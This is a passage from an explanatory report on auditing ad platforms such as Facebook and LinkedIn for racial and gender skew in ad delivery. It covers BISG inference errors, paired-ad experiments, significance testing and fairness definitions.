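The first term is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. The second is the share of the whole group that lives in that area. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a ZIP code is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. The score is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white. The two scores add up to 1.8, so someone with that surname in that ZIP code has a 1.2 ÷ 1.8 = 67% chance of being Black.

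To build a list, the auditor must choose a threshold for turning this probability into a label. Meta uses 50% when it estimates users' race for the settlement. At that threshold, everyone in the example is labelled Black, and a third of the labels are wrong. At a threshold of 70%, none of these people gets a label, so the auditor cannot use them.

*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) measured BISG's errors on a sample of 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race was known. With a 50% threshold, only about half of the people BISG labelled Black were Black, while 47% were white and 3% belonged to other groups. The label "white" was more reliable: more than 82% of those people were white and 14% were Black. An auditor who drew 15,000 people with each label, aiming for an even split, would get a list that was about one-third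 Black. Raising the threshold to 70% reduced the white share of those labelled Black from 47% to 38%, but it also leaves fewer people to advertise to.

### Why inference errors hide a skew

Suppose a platform shows a job ad to 8% of Black people and 12% of everyone else, and shows a neutral ad to 10% of everyone. If an auditor targets both ads at accurate lists of 10,000 Black people and 10,000 white people, the job ad reaches 800 Black people and 1,200 white people. The people who see the job ad are therefore 40% Black, compared with 50% for the neutral ad, a skew of ten percentage points.

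Now suppose the auditor uses BISG, with error rates close to those in North Carolina. Half of the "Black" list is not Black, so the job ad reaches 400 + 600 = 1,000 people on it. The "white" list is 14% Black, so the ad reaches 112 + 1,032 = 1,144 people on it. The audience appears to be 46.6% Black, and the measured skew is only 3.4 points.

Imana and colleagues prove that in their model, errors of this kind always make a real skew look smaller and do not create one where none exists. They also simulated audits with lists totalling 10,000 people and about 650 impressions per ad. When the job ad's audience was between about 37% and 46% Black instead of 50%, accurate lists would have revealed the skew, but the errors hid it. With larger lists, the errors hid a narrower range of skews. On this evidence, an audit based on BISG is more convincing when it finds a skew than when it finds none.

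The proof assumes that the platform responds to people's true race, or to behaviour closely tied to it, independently of the errors in BISG. Imana and colleagues defend this partly by noting that Meta's delivery decisions draw on detailed behavioural data. The assumption could still fail if a platform relied heavily on location. It might then treat white residents of mostly Black neighbourhoods like their neighbours, and BISG is likely to mislabel those same residents. The measured skew could then be larger than the true one. In a study of Uber users that Imana and colleagues cite, race inference overstated some disparities and understated others, but was still useful for finding their direction.

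### Correcting the errors

If the auditor knows the error rates, it is possible to work backwards from the platform's totals. In the example, let *x* be the rate at which the platform showed the job ad to Black people and *y* the rate for everyone else. The two lists give two equations:

**5,000*x* + 5,000*y* = 1,000**

**1,400*x* + 8,600*y* = 1,144**

The solution is *x* = 8% and *y* = 12%, the rates the platform used. The auditor can then recalculate how many Black people saw each ad. The corrected audience is 24% Black for the job ad and 32% Black for the neutral one, a skew of about eight points. The skew is less than ten points because mislabelling left fewer Black people in the audience to begin with.

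This is essentially the correction that Imana and colleagues propose. It needs only the totals that platforms already report and error rates measured on people of known race, who should resemble the audience as closely as possible. In their simulations, it revealed skews that the errors had hidden. They have not tried it on real ads, and they note that it corrects for the average error but not for uncertainty about the error rates.

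The correction also magnifies chance differences. Suppose that both ads are neutral, but by luck the first reaches 978 people on the "Black" list and 1,022 on the "white" list, while the second reaches 1,000 on each. The gap is 1.1 points, too small to pass a standard test for a difference between two proportions. The correction enlarges it to nearly three points. The test assumes the platform reported the corrected figures directly, so it now finds a significant skew. The simulations model only the average error, so they do not show how often this would happen in practice. Until someone measures the false-alarm rate, an auditor should not rely on a skew that appears only after correction.

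### People whom the platform does not label

Gender is easier to measure than race on Facebook, where users state it themselves. Ali and colleagues found that at most 1% of their audiences had no gender category. Google takes gender from users' settings or infers it from their browsing, and labels a significant share of people "unknown", probably in part because many people search without logging in.

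The more people of unknown gender an ad reaches, the less an auditor can conclude. Suppose an ad reaches 550 men, 450 women and 10 people of unknown gender. Men make up between 54.5% and 55.4% of the audience, depending on how many of the ten are men. With 300 unknown people, the range is 42% to 65%, and the auditor cannot tell whether the ad reached more men or more women.

Corpus and Koenecke left out users of unknown gender when they calculated skew, because the agency's baseline covered only men and women. They then ran simulations to see how much this mattered. Their estimates changed little if they assumed that the unknown users were equally likely to be men or women, or had the same mix as the labelled users. If they assumed that 58% of the unknown users were men, the skew towards men grew.

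Unknown users are also unlikely to be a random sample. Corpus and Koenecke cite evidence that people who leave few traces online tend to have lower incomes or less education, and that non-binary people are more likely to lack a label. A measure that omits unknown users can therefore miss the people a public service most wants to reach. Meta's calculations under the settlement also omit impressions to people of unknown gender, so the company could meet its gender targets even if it rarely showed these people housing ads.

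Platforms' demographic labels may also be wrong. Platforms do not publish how accurate the labels are, and outside tests have produced conflicting results. If Google mislabels men and women more or less at random, the true skew is larger than the measured one, as with BISG.

Even accurate labels cover only the categories that a platform or a voter file provides. At the time of the 2019 study, Facebook let users enter a custom gender, with about 60 suggestions, but its reports to advertisers used only "female", "male" and "uncategorized". Ali and colleagues could not tell whether people with a custom gender were counted as "uncategorized", and they measured skew only between men and women.

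They likewise compared only Black and white voters, who made up 93% of the 7.56 million people in their North Carolina records. Their results therefore cannot show whether Facebook under-delivered job ads to Asian American or Native American users. An auditor could extend the location method to a third racial group by adding a third set of regions and rotating the groups among them. But the remaining voters, including those with no recorded race, number only about 530,000, too few to supply several groups with lists of 400,000.

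## Isolating the platform's choices with paired ads

An auditor who knows the make-up of an audience can measure who saw an ad, but that measurement doesn't show why the ad reached those people. An ad could reach mostly men, however the platform rated it, because other advertisers were bidding heavily for women that day or because more men were online. Auditors usually get round this problem by running paired ads, which start at the same time, target the same audience with the same budget, and differ in one respect, such as the picture. Both ads face the same competing advertisers and the same people online, so those conditions cannot by themselves explain why one ad reaches more men than the other.

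Take an auction in which the best rival score falls anywhere between 0 and 4 cents for a man, and between 0 and 6 cents for a woman. An auditor enters an ad for warehouse work and an ad for nursing. If the platform scored both ads at 3 cents for everyone, each would have an audience that was 60% male. Suppose instead that it scores the warehouse ad at only 2 cents for women, and the nursing ad at only 2 cents for men:

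| Ad | Men's auctions won | Women's auctions won | Male share of audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either ad, if content made no difference | 75% | 50% | 60% |
| Warehouse ad | 75% | 33% | 69% |
| Nursing ad | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On its own, the nursing ad looks balanced. The platform's different treatment of the two ads is visible only in the gap of 19 percentage points between them. The gap doesn't show how much each ad's audience differs from the one a neutral ad would have reached, so some auditors run a neutral ad alongside the pair.

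### From the whole ad to the picture

Ali and colleagues used this design for most of their 2019 experiments on Facebook, and each experiment ruled out a possible explanation for the skew. They began with ads for bodybuilding and cosmetics, which they expected to reach very different audiences. They targeted both ads at American adults without selecting by gender. The bodybuilding ad's audience was more than 75% male on average, and the cosmetics ad's was more than 90% female.

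To find out which part of the ad was responsible, the researchers stripped both ads down to a blank white image and a link, one to bodybuilding.com and the other to the website of the magazine *Elle*. The audience was then 48% male for the bodybuilding ad and 40% male for the cosmetics ad, so even the link may have made some difference. Restoring the text or the headline changed little. With the pictures restored, the audiences were 91% male for bodybuilding and 5% male for cosmetics, and putting the words back as well made no significant difference.

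They then swapped the two pictures and found that the text still had some effect on who saw the ads. The cosmetics picture drew a mostly female audience even with the bodybuilding text, but the bodybuilding picture with the cosmetics text reached a fairly even mix of men and women.

### Ruling out viewers' reactions

A picture could affect delivery in two ways. Men might click more often on the bodybuilding picture, and Facebook might learn from those clicks and show it to more men. Or Facebook's software might recognise what is in the picture and choose an audience before anyone reacts. The audiences differed from the start of delivery, which favours the second explanation.

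In a further test, Ali and colleagues swapped the two ads' pictures after both ads had run for 6 hours and 32 minutes. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women had reversed. Neither men's nor women's click rates changed significantly, so clicks are unlikely to have caused the reversal.

Facebook may also record other reactions that it does not report to advertisers, such as how long people look at an ad. The researchers therefore made pictures that viewers could not see. They chose five pictures they expected to appeal to men and five they expected to appeal to women, and made a 98% transparent copy of each. The file still contained the picture, but on a white background it looked like a blank square. They confirmed this by targeting the ads at themselves. They had to use the reach objective, because under the traffic objective Facebook adjusted the contrast and made the pictures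 visible again.

They ran 25 ads at once with the same words and link. Ten used the ordinary pictures, ten used the near-transparent copies and five used truly blank images. Among users drawn from random phone numbers, the audiences were about 43% male for the "male" pictures and 39% male for the "female" ones. Among all US users, the figures were 58% and 44%. In both tests, the invisible copies reached much the same audiences as the visible originals.

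People who saw only white squares could not have reacted differently to the pictures hidden in them, so Facebook's software must have analysed the image files and delivered the ads according to their content. This rules out reactions to the test ads as the cause, but the software may well have learned from reactions to earlier ads which pictures attract men or women. The skew also appeared under the reach objective, so an advertiser cannot count on avoiding it by not optimising for clicks.

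### Eleven jobs and a set of homes

Ali and colleagues next ran more realistic ads, starting with ads for lists of the year's best albums. Using the location method to infer race, they found that the audience was 45% white for a general list, 80% for a country music list and 13% for a hip-hop list. Many people would say the optimiser was working as it should, since tastes in music differ, but the same behaviour is harder to defend for job ads.

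The job ads covered eleven occupations, from medicine, law and artificial intelligence to cleaning, supermarket work, logging and taxi driving. Each occupation had its own ad text and a link to real vacancies. The researchers made five versions of each ad, picturing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or nobody. All 55 ads ran for 24 hours with the traffic objective and targeted the same list of about 1.8 million North Carolina voters.

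The lumber ads reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The janitor ads reached one that was more than 65% female and more than 75% Black. These figures combine the five versions of each ad, so they do not depend on a single photograph.

The racial figures for jobs need more caution than the gender figures, because the researchers did not repeat the job ads with the regions swapped. Some of the apparent racial skew could therefore come from differences between the regions.

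The researchers did swap the regions for the housing ads. These ads offered homes to rent or buy, with wording and pictures that suggested a low or high price. Each ran for 12 hours, alongside a generic ad that linked to Google's home page. The audience for luxury rentals was about 73% Black, compared with about 51% for cheap houses to buy. There was little skew by gender.

The generic ad's audience was about 72% Black, although the uploaded lists were half white and half Black. The luxury rental ad's audience was similar, so that ad looks skewed when compared with the lists but not when compared with the generic ad. Relative to the generic ad, the ad for cheap houses leaned towards white users by about 20 points.

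Ali and colleagues caution that their results describe only their own ads. Their lumber ads reached mostly white men, but other employers' lumber ads may not. They also can't tell which features of the job ads mattered, because the text, picture and link all changed from one job to the next. Still, they found such large differences in a small set of fairly ordinary ads that real employers' ads are probably affected too.

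### How large a gap has to be

Two ads never reach exactly the same mix of people, even if the platform treats them identically. To decide whether a gap is more than luck, auditors commonly use a Z test for two proportions:

**Z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of one group, such as women, in the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of viewers, and p is the group's share of both audiences combined. The denominator is the typical size of a gap that arises by chance. Ali and colleagues required a Z of at least 2.576 in either direction, which chance alone produces about once in 100 comparisons. In their 2021 study of job ads, Imana and colleagues used 1.96, which chance alone produces about five times in 100.

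Suppose one ad's audience is 55% women and the other's is 45%, with 1,000 viewers each. The combined share is 50%, so the denominator is √(0.25 × 0.002) = 0.0224, and Z is 0.10 ÷ 0.0224 = 4.47, well above both thresholds. Now suppose the shares are 52.5% and 47.5%, with 340 viewers each. The denominator rises to 0.0383, and Z is only 0.05 ÷ 0.0383 = 1.30.

The second result does not show that the platform treats the ads alike. An audit of this size would detect a true five-point gap only about a quarter of the time, even at the easier threshold of 1.96. To detect it four times out of five, the auditor would need nearly 1,600 viewers per ad, but the smallest campaigns in the 2021 study had only about 340 impressions.

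### Where the comparison can fail

Paired ads compete with each other as well as with other advertisers' ads. If a nursing ad narrowly beats a lumber ad for a slot shown to a woman, the lumber ad loses a viewer it might have reached if it had run alone, and the gap between the two ads' audiences widens. To limit this effect, Ali and colleagues gave repeat copies of an ad separate audiences in many of their tests. They found equivalent skews when they targeted all US users instead, and concluded that competition among their own ads was not an important cause of the skews.

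When an auditor reuses an audience, responses to one pair of ads may also affect who sees the next, so Imana and colleagues built several equivalent audiences. The number of available voters limits how many such audiences an auditor can build, and all 55 of the 2019 job ads went to one list.

An auditor who makes more comparisons should expect more false alarms. Eleven jobs form 55 pairs, so with a false-alarm rate of one in 100, luck alone would produce about half a "significant" result on average. Ali and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests and here raises the threshold for Z to about 3.7. Most of the differences between jobs remained significant. On LinkedIn, Imana and colleagues made nine comparisons at the 1.96 threshold, and one narrowly passed with a Z of at most 2.15. If the nine were independent, the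 chance of at least one passing by luck would be 37%.

The Z test also assumes that observations are independent, but impressions often are not, because one person can see the same ad several times. If the 1,000 viewers in the first worked example were really 1,000 impressions, with each person seeing the ad four times, each percentage would be based on only 250 people and Z would fall from 4.47 to 2.24. Ali and colleagues avoided this problem by counting people reached, whereas Imana and colleagues counted impressions. Even when people are counted, the same person may see both ads, and only the platform can check how often this happens.

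The same competition can also affect two paired ads differently. In the auction at the start of this section, suppose the platform scores one ad at 3 cents and the other at 6 cents for everyone, because it expects the second to be popular with both men and women. The first ad's audience is 60% male, while the second ad wins every auction and so reaches an audience that is 50% male. This ten-point gap arises even though the platform doesn't predict that men and women will respond differently. In the budget experiment, however, a fifty-fold increase in spending moved the male share by only slightly more than ten points. An effect of this kind could explain a small gap between paired ads, but hardly one of 91% against 5%.

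### The same test in Europe

AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* describes a test on Facebook and Google in Germany, Poland, France, Spain and Switzerland. The organisation, which investigates automated systems, advertised six jobs and targeted the ads only by location. In Germany, Facebook showed the truck-driver ad to 4,864 men and 386 women (93% male) and the child-care ad, which ran at the same time, to 258 men and 6,456 women (4% male). The Z score for the gap is about 97, and it would still be above 30 if each person had seen the ads ten times.

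AlgorithmWatch then repeated the test of words and pictures in France. It ran ads for the same page of truck-driving jobs, using a gender-inclusive job title in one and only the feminine title in another. In two more, it replaced the picture of a truck with a country road in one and cosmetics in the other. As in the American experiments, the pictures affected whether Facebook showed the ad to men or women more than the words did.

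The results on Google were weaker and less consistent. The audiences for different jobs were never more than 20 points apart, and in Germany the truck-driver ad was the one shown most to women. Google also required a manual limit on the price per click, while Facebook set the bids itself, so the test does not establish that Google's optimiser is fairer. Platforms can also interrupt such tests, as Facebook did when it suspended all the Spanish ads after a few hours as a supposed "get rich quick scheme".

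The campaign group Global Witness ran a similar test in Britain. It advertised four real vacancies and specified only that viewers should be adults in the UK, according to The Independent's *Facebook accused of allowing sexist job advertising by campaign group*. Arab News' *Facebook slammed over sexist job advertising* (2021) reports that the audience was 96% male for mechanics, 75% male for pilots, 77% female for psychologists and 95% female for nursery nurses.

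Global Witness extended the test to France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India and South Africa in 2023. The British news site Ekklesia reported that across these countries and the UK, men made up 90.9% of the audience for mechanic ads, and women 78.6% of the audience for preschool-teacher ads. Women were the majority of those who saw the psychologist ad in Europe and South Africa but only 39% in India, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook faces new allegations of gender discrimination* (2023). This is consistent with the software learning from local users, but local differences in who uses Facebook, or in the price of reaching women, could also contribute.

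Meta replied that it does not allow employers to target job ads by gender, according to a copy of the group's report in the AI Incident Database. This reply does not address delivery, which is what the tests measured. The Dutch results led to a complaint, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found against Meta, according to Dotto (2025) in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*.

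### Political ads that looked identical

Ali, Sapiezynski and three co-authors also applied the design to politics in *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019). They targeted lists of registered Democrats and Republicans in North Carolina with ads for Bernie Sanders, for Donald Trump and for voting in general. Democrats made up 69% of those who saw the Sanders ad, 39% of those who saw the Trump ad and 47% of those who saw the general voting ad.

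When the researchers targeted people who had donated to the two campaigns, they found no significant differences. They speculate that Facebook may not have known enough about the donors to predict their interests. The donor test also used two audiences instead of four, so it was less likely to detect a skew.

Their next experiment was a stricter version of the one with near-transparent pictures. Facebook's software visits the page an ad links to before approving the ad. The researchers made three copies of an ad that showed an American flag and urged people to register to vote. For each copy, their server gave Facebook's software a different page (a copy of Trump's campaign page, a copy of Sanders's or a neutral page) but sent everyone who clicked to the same government site. The three ads were therefore identical for users and differed only in the page Facebook's software received.

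Delivery still favoured the side whose page Facebook had read. To reach the same number of conservatives, the ad with Sanders's page behind it cost 1.5 times as much as the one with Trump's. To reach the same number of liberals, the Trump version cost 1.2 times as much as the Sanders version. A higher overall score for one ad could not produce this result, because each version was cheaper to show to its own side.

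The researchers also tested whether an advertiser could overcome the skew with time and money. For a week, they spent up to $100 a day on each combination of ad and audience, and told Facebook to show the ad to each person only once. In a conservative audience, the Trump ad reached 21,792 people and the Sanders ad 17,964, while the neutral ad reached about 23,000. In a liberal audience, the Sanders ad ended up costing $21 per thousand people and the Trump ad more than $40. Both ads still reached the other side's supporters, but at a higher price. The skews were similar when the researchers ran some of the rival ads separately so that the ads could not compete with each other.

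### The person in the picture

The 2019 job ads did not show whether Facebook's ad delivery depends on the race or gender of the person pictured. Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, using 100 stock photographs balanced by race, gender and five age groups. Each photograph appeared in an otherwise identical ad for a career guide. The researchers ran every ad twice, once to white voters in Florida and Black voters in North Carolina, and once with the states swapped. Using whole states reduced the share of impressions outside the chosen areas from about 10% in 2019 to less than 1%.

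Pictures of Black people reached an audience that was 74% Black, compared with 56% for pictures of white people. Gender did not show the same pattern, as the audience was 51% female for pictures of women and 53% female for pictures of men. The audience's gender also varied with the age of the person pictured. Pictures of children went more to women, while pictures of teenage girls reached an audience that was 57% male, partly because Facebook showed many pictures of younger women to men over 55.

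Stock photographs also differ in lighting, clothes and expression, so Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test with computer-generated faces. They varied the apparent age, race and gender of five faces and kept the rest of each image as constant as they could. The effect of race remained. For adults, the audience was 81% Black when the face looked Black and 50% Black when it looked white. The control was imperfect for gender, because making a face look female also tended to give it a broader smile.

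They then placed the generated faces on backgrounds for the same eleven jobs and declared the ads to Facebook as employment ads, so that its special targeting restrictions applied. The lumber ad's audience was 55% Black when the ad showed a Black man's face and 28% Black when it showed a white man's. Ads for most of the jobs skewed in the same direction, though by varying amounts, and the pictured person's gender had no consistent effect. An employer who pictures a Black worker to show that everyone is welcome may therefore also be changing who sees the ad, probably without knowing it.

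The experiment also supports the earlier finding that ads for different jobs reach different racial groups. Audiences still differed clearly by occupation, even though the researchers had swapped the regions this time.

### Later extensions and Meta's own data

Researchers have since extended the method beyond test ads for jobs. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) compares pairs of ads for schools, some with pictures from the schools' real advertising. In 2025, Imana and colleagues adapted paired ads to test Meta's system for reducing skew, and in 2026 Corpus and Koenecke measured skew in a live public campaign.

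Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) studied far more ads in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, which analyses 181,890 A/B tests that advertisers had run on Meta's platforms. In an A/B test, Meta randomly assigns each person to one version of a campaign and that person can't see the other, so paired ads don't compete for the same person. Four of the five researchers worked for Meta, one of them part-time.

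They compared the audiences on age, gender and other characteristics, and on 72 numbers that Meta uses to summarise each user when ranking ads. They called a difference meaningful if it exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, which for gender is about ten percentage points. By this measure, 22% of all comparisons showed a meaningful difference, though many of the tests deliberately used different targeting or budgets.

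The researchers therefore looked separately at 46,912 tests in which both versions had the same goal, audience, budget and bidding. In tests that optimised for conversions, 14.4% of comparisons still showed a meaningful difference, compared with 5.1% in awareness campaigns. This fits the idea that the optimiser selects people more heavily when it has to predict what they will do.

Burtch and colleagues found no evidence that audiences differed in the most tightly controlled awareness tests, which used single still images and showed the ad to each person about once. Only three tests in the original sample met all the conditions, and a search over two years found 17 more. Another test, of five images shown only in Facebook's news feed, gave the same result.

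By contrast, the near-transparent pictures produced a skew under the reach objective in 2019. Meta's system may have changed since then, but the two sets of images also served different purposes. Ali and colleagues chose pictures with a strong contrast between stereotypes, whereas ordinary advertisers often compare similar pictures of the same product, which an optimiser is less likely to show to different people. Burtch and colleagues warn that their recommended settings do not guarantee equal audiences. They also did not compare audiences by race, the characteristic that the person pictured most clearly affected in 2022.

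## Testing whether qualifications or interests explain the skew

Paired ads can show that a platform's software chose different audiences for two ads, but the platform may still defend the choice. The lumber and janitor ads of 2019 were for different kinds of work, so Facebook could say that it had shown each ad to the people best qualified for the job or most interested in it. Qualifications are a possible legal defence. Interest needs a separate test because people can be qualified for jobs they don't want.

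### Two employers, one kind of job

Imana and colleagues designed their 2021 audit to rule out qualifications as an explanation. They advertised delivery jobs at Domino's and at Instacart, which employed a much larger share of women. Most people who could deliver pizza could also deliver groceries, so a platform that selected only for qualifications would show both ads to about the same mix of men and women. If the Domino's ad reaches a larger share of men than the Instacart ad, the software must be responding to something else, such as who clicked on the company's earlier ads.

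| Job | Employer with more men | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (more than 50% of drivers are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women hold 17.9% of such jobs at car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (women hold 62% of such jobs in jewellery stores) |

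The workforce figures are rough, but the researchers only needed to know which employer had more men. The Domino's figure comes from a British pay-gap report, although the advertised job was in North Carolina, and the figures for the sales jobs describe whole industries.

In February 2021 the researchers ran each pair on Facebook and on LinkedIn, and repeated the test with three audiences of North Carolina voters. Each ad had a budget of $50 and ran for up to a day. The ads linked to real vacancies and used gender-neutral words and pictures, such as a company logo. The researchers chose the conversion objective, as an employer who wants applications probably would. Every ad received at least 340 impressions, and many received several thousand.

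On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a statistically significant skew that matched the existing workforces. More men saw the Domino's ad, for example, and more women saw the Netflix ad. For the sales jobs, the Z scores were 11 or more. With 2,000 impressions per ad, a score of 11 would mean a gap of about 17 percentage points.

The design works only if the two jobs in a pair need similar skills. This assumption is most plausible for the drivers. Selling cars takes different knowledge from selling jewellery, and an engineer who suits Nvidia may not suit Netflix. But such differences could explain the results only if they favoured men at the employer with the more male workforce in all three pairs. That is possible, but it is less plausible than the software having learned the skew from past behaviour.

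The results describe Facebook in 2021. Meta has since extended its system for reducing skew in housing ads to job and credit ads, as Imana and colleagues explain in their 2025 evaluation.

### What the LinkedIn result rules out

On LinkedIn, eight of the nine comparisons showed no significant skew. The exception, one run of the sales ads, may have been a false positive. The direction of its skew is also unclear, because Imana and colleagues call it the opposite of what they expected but also write that more women saw the Reeds ad, which is what they had expected.

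LinkedIn's vice president of engineering said that the findings "align with our own internal review", according to Gadgets 360 (2021). They are certainly a good sign for LinkedIn, but the samples were small. The researchers published full counts for one of the three audiences, and these give the following gaps, where a positive number means that the employer with more women also reached more women:

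| Job | Impressions of known gender | Women's share, employer with more men | Women's share, employer with more women | Gap in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | 474 and 426 | 49.2% | 54.5% | +5.3 (−1.2 to +11.8) |
| Software engineer | 490 and 512 | 52.7% | 53.1% | +0.5 (−5.7 to +6.7) |
| Sales associate | 305 and 358 | 52.5% | 46.4% | −6.1 (−13.7 to +1.5) |

LinkedIn very probably did not have a 17-point gap for any of the jobs in this audience. But a test of this size would detect a true gap four times out of five only if the gap were at least about 9 to 11 points. The drivers' gap of 5.3 points is in the expected direction, but the data cannot show whether it is real.

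The LinkedIn measurements were also less precise than the Facebook ones. The researchers had to infer gender from location, which LinkedIn hides when two or fewer people in a county see an ad. This removed 31% to 44% of the impressions in the table. Any wrong matches between names and accounts would tend to make a real gap look smaller.

Pairs of this kind also cannot detect a skew that affects a whole occupation. If LinkedIn showed every software job mostly to men, the Nvidia and Netflix ads could have equally male audiences, with no gap between them. The result therefore suggests that LinkedIn did not strongly reproduce differences between employers, but it doesn't show that men and women saw the same kinds of jobs.

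### When the advertiser asks only for reach

A platform could also blame the employer for choosing the conversion objective, because more men than women may be likely to act on an ad for Domino's. Imana and colleagues therefore repeated the Facebook tests with the reach objective.

| Job | Significant runs, conversions | Significant runs, reach |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
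| Software engineer | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sales associate | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The gaps between paired ads were smaller with the reach objective for all three jobs, but most of the skews remained significant. The conversion objective may therefore add to a skew that exists without it. The evidence for this added effect is weaker than the evidence of skew within each pair, because the researchers ran the reach and conversion campaigns at different times and with different audiences. However, Burtch and colleagues' comparison of conversion and awareness campaigns also suggests that the conversion objective adds to the skew.

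An employer can probably reduce the skew by choosing the reach objective, but Facebook would then stop looking for likely applicants, and the audience might still be unbalanced. Imana and colleagues argue that Facebook is responsible for any skew under reach, because the advertiser has not asked it to predict who will respond.

### For-profit and public colleges

The same three researchers adapted their design to race in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*. In the United States, Black students make up 25% of the student body at for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. The researchers thought Meta's software might reproduce this difference even when both kinds of college advertised to the same people.

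They paired Strayer University, where 79% of students are Black, with Colorado State University (7%). They also paired American InterContinental University (29%) with Fort Hays State University (2%), and Monroe College (42%) with Arizona State University (7%). All six colleges offered part-time online degrees and admitted about half or more of their applicants, so differences in applicants' school results should matter little.

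The ads ran between April 2023 and April 2024. Each pair ran once to 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters in North Carolina, and once with the two groups' regions swapped. The ads had the same wording except for the college's name, and showed a logo or a campus without people. Each ad reached at least 1,500 people.

In all six comparisons, the for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black people than the public college's ad. Five of the differences remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. The exception was one of the two runs for American InterContinental, whose student body differs least from that of the public college it was paired with.

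The researchers then used pictures from the colleges' own advertising, chosen to reflect that the for-profit colleges more often showed Black faces and the public colleges more often showed white ones. The gap was larger than with the neutral ads for all three pairs. In one run for Strayer and Colorado State, it was 11 percentage points, compared with 7 for the neutral ads.

A further test used ads for DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. The audience for the DeVry ad was 52% Black, compared with 44% for a Colorado State ad that ran at the same time. The other two pairs of ads differed in the same direction, and two of the three gaps were significant.

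Qualifications can't easily explain these results, but familiarity might. Black users may be more likely to know Strayer's name or to have relatives who studied there. The researchers acknowledge this and tried to limit its effect by avoiding elite colleges and choosing an audience with no particular tie to the colleges' locations. Even so, Black users may really have been more interested in the for-profit colleges.

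Any greater interest in for-profit colleges among racial minorities may itself be a product of advertising. These colleges have historically aimed their marketing disproportionately at racial minorities, and Meta's software learns from how people respond to ads. Seeing more ads for something is also not always an advantage. According to research that the audit cites, students at for-profit colleges default on their loans more often and earn less than comparable students elsewhere.

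### The case for showing people what they want

In response to the 2021 audit, a Facebook spokesperson told The Intercept (2021) that the company uses many signals to show people the ads "they will be most interested in". There is a reasonable case for this, because each ad shown takes the place of another, and delivering every ad equally would often mean showing people things they don't want. Corpus and Koenecke accept that skewed delivery also benefits advertisers when groups differ in how often they respond.

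One could also define fairness by responses instead of impressions. Baumann describes one such standard, predictive parity, which an ad meets if men and women who see it click at the same rate. Lambrecht and Tucker's STEM careers ad failed this test, but the result does not help the platform's case, because the women who saw the ad clicked more often than the men.

*Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) formally defines a kind of fairness that allows for people wanting different things. It starts from an older principle, individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for people who are similar in the relevant respect. Suppose three equally qualified students each want an interview with a different employer. Individual fairness requires that all three have the same chance of each interview, so on average only one gets the interview they wanted. Giving each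 student their preferred interview would suit everyone better, but it would break the rule.

Their alternative lets a platform treat similar people differently if the difference is in line with what those people prefer. Write π(*i*) for the mix of ads that person *i* sees. The mix is fair to *i*, compared with another person *j*, if there is some alternative mix *p* for which both of these hold:

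**D(*p*, π(*j*)) ≤ d(*i*, *j*)**

***i* likes π(*i*) at least as much as *p***

Here D measures how much two mixes of ads differ, and d measures how much the two people differ in the relevant respect. The alternative *p* is a mix that individual fairness would have allowed. In advertising, each kind of ad has its own d, because a difference between people that matters for toy ads may not matter for job ads.

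Suppose two programmers are equally qualified for a technical job, and one is a parent. The parent sees the job ad in 20% of slots and toy ads in 80%, while the other programmer sees the reverse. For the job ad, d is zero, so the alternative mix must show it to the parent in 80% of slots. The delivery is fair if the parent prefers the mix with more toy ads and unfair if the parent would rather have seen more of the job ad, but an auditor would measure the same delivery in both cases.

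Kim and colleagues also give a version for groups. If an ad reached 60% of men and 40% of women, the platform would have to show that at least 20% of all the women missed the ad and did not mind missing it. Showing that women were less interested on average would not be enough, because the women who missed the ad might be the ones who wanted it.

Kim and colleagues demonstrate a weakness in their own definition. Suppose everyone wants to see a job ad, but a platform earns more by showing one worthless ad to half the users and a different worthless ad to the rest. If the platform had to treat everyone alike, it would earn most by showing them all the job ad. Under the preference-informed rule, it can show the worthless ads, because no user would prefer another user's ad to their own. The researchers suggest requiring a minimum level of benefit to prevent this.

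The rule also requires the platform to know what people prefer. Kim and colleagues warn that the platform may estimate a minority's preferences less accurately, and that the experimenting needed to learn preferences may itself treat people unfairly. Platforms mostly infer preferences from clicks and other behaviour, so the interest defence depends on how reliable that evidence is.

### Clicks as evidence of what people want

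Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that users' behaviour can mislead a platform about what they want, even if the platform cares only about their welfare. They compare the platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest may have wanted to stop.

In one model of social media use, a person has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each post, there is a fixed chance that the impulsive side takes over and the person keeps reading automatically. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to continue. Suppose someone gets value from an average of five posts per visit. If the impulsive side takes over after half the posts, the average visit lasts six posts. If it takes over after 90% of them, the average visit lasts 14 posts, but the person still gets value from only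 five. A platform that treats longer visits as a sign of satisfaction would conclude that it had improved.

This argument applies only partly to job ads, because few people click on vacancies compulsively. But a click takes little thought, and a striking picture may attract people who have no intention of applying. Optimising for link clicks could then show the ad to people who like the picture rather than people who want the job.

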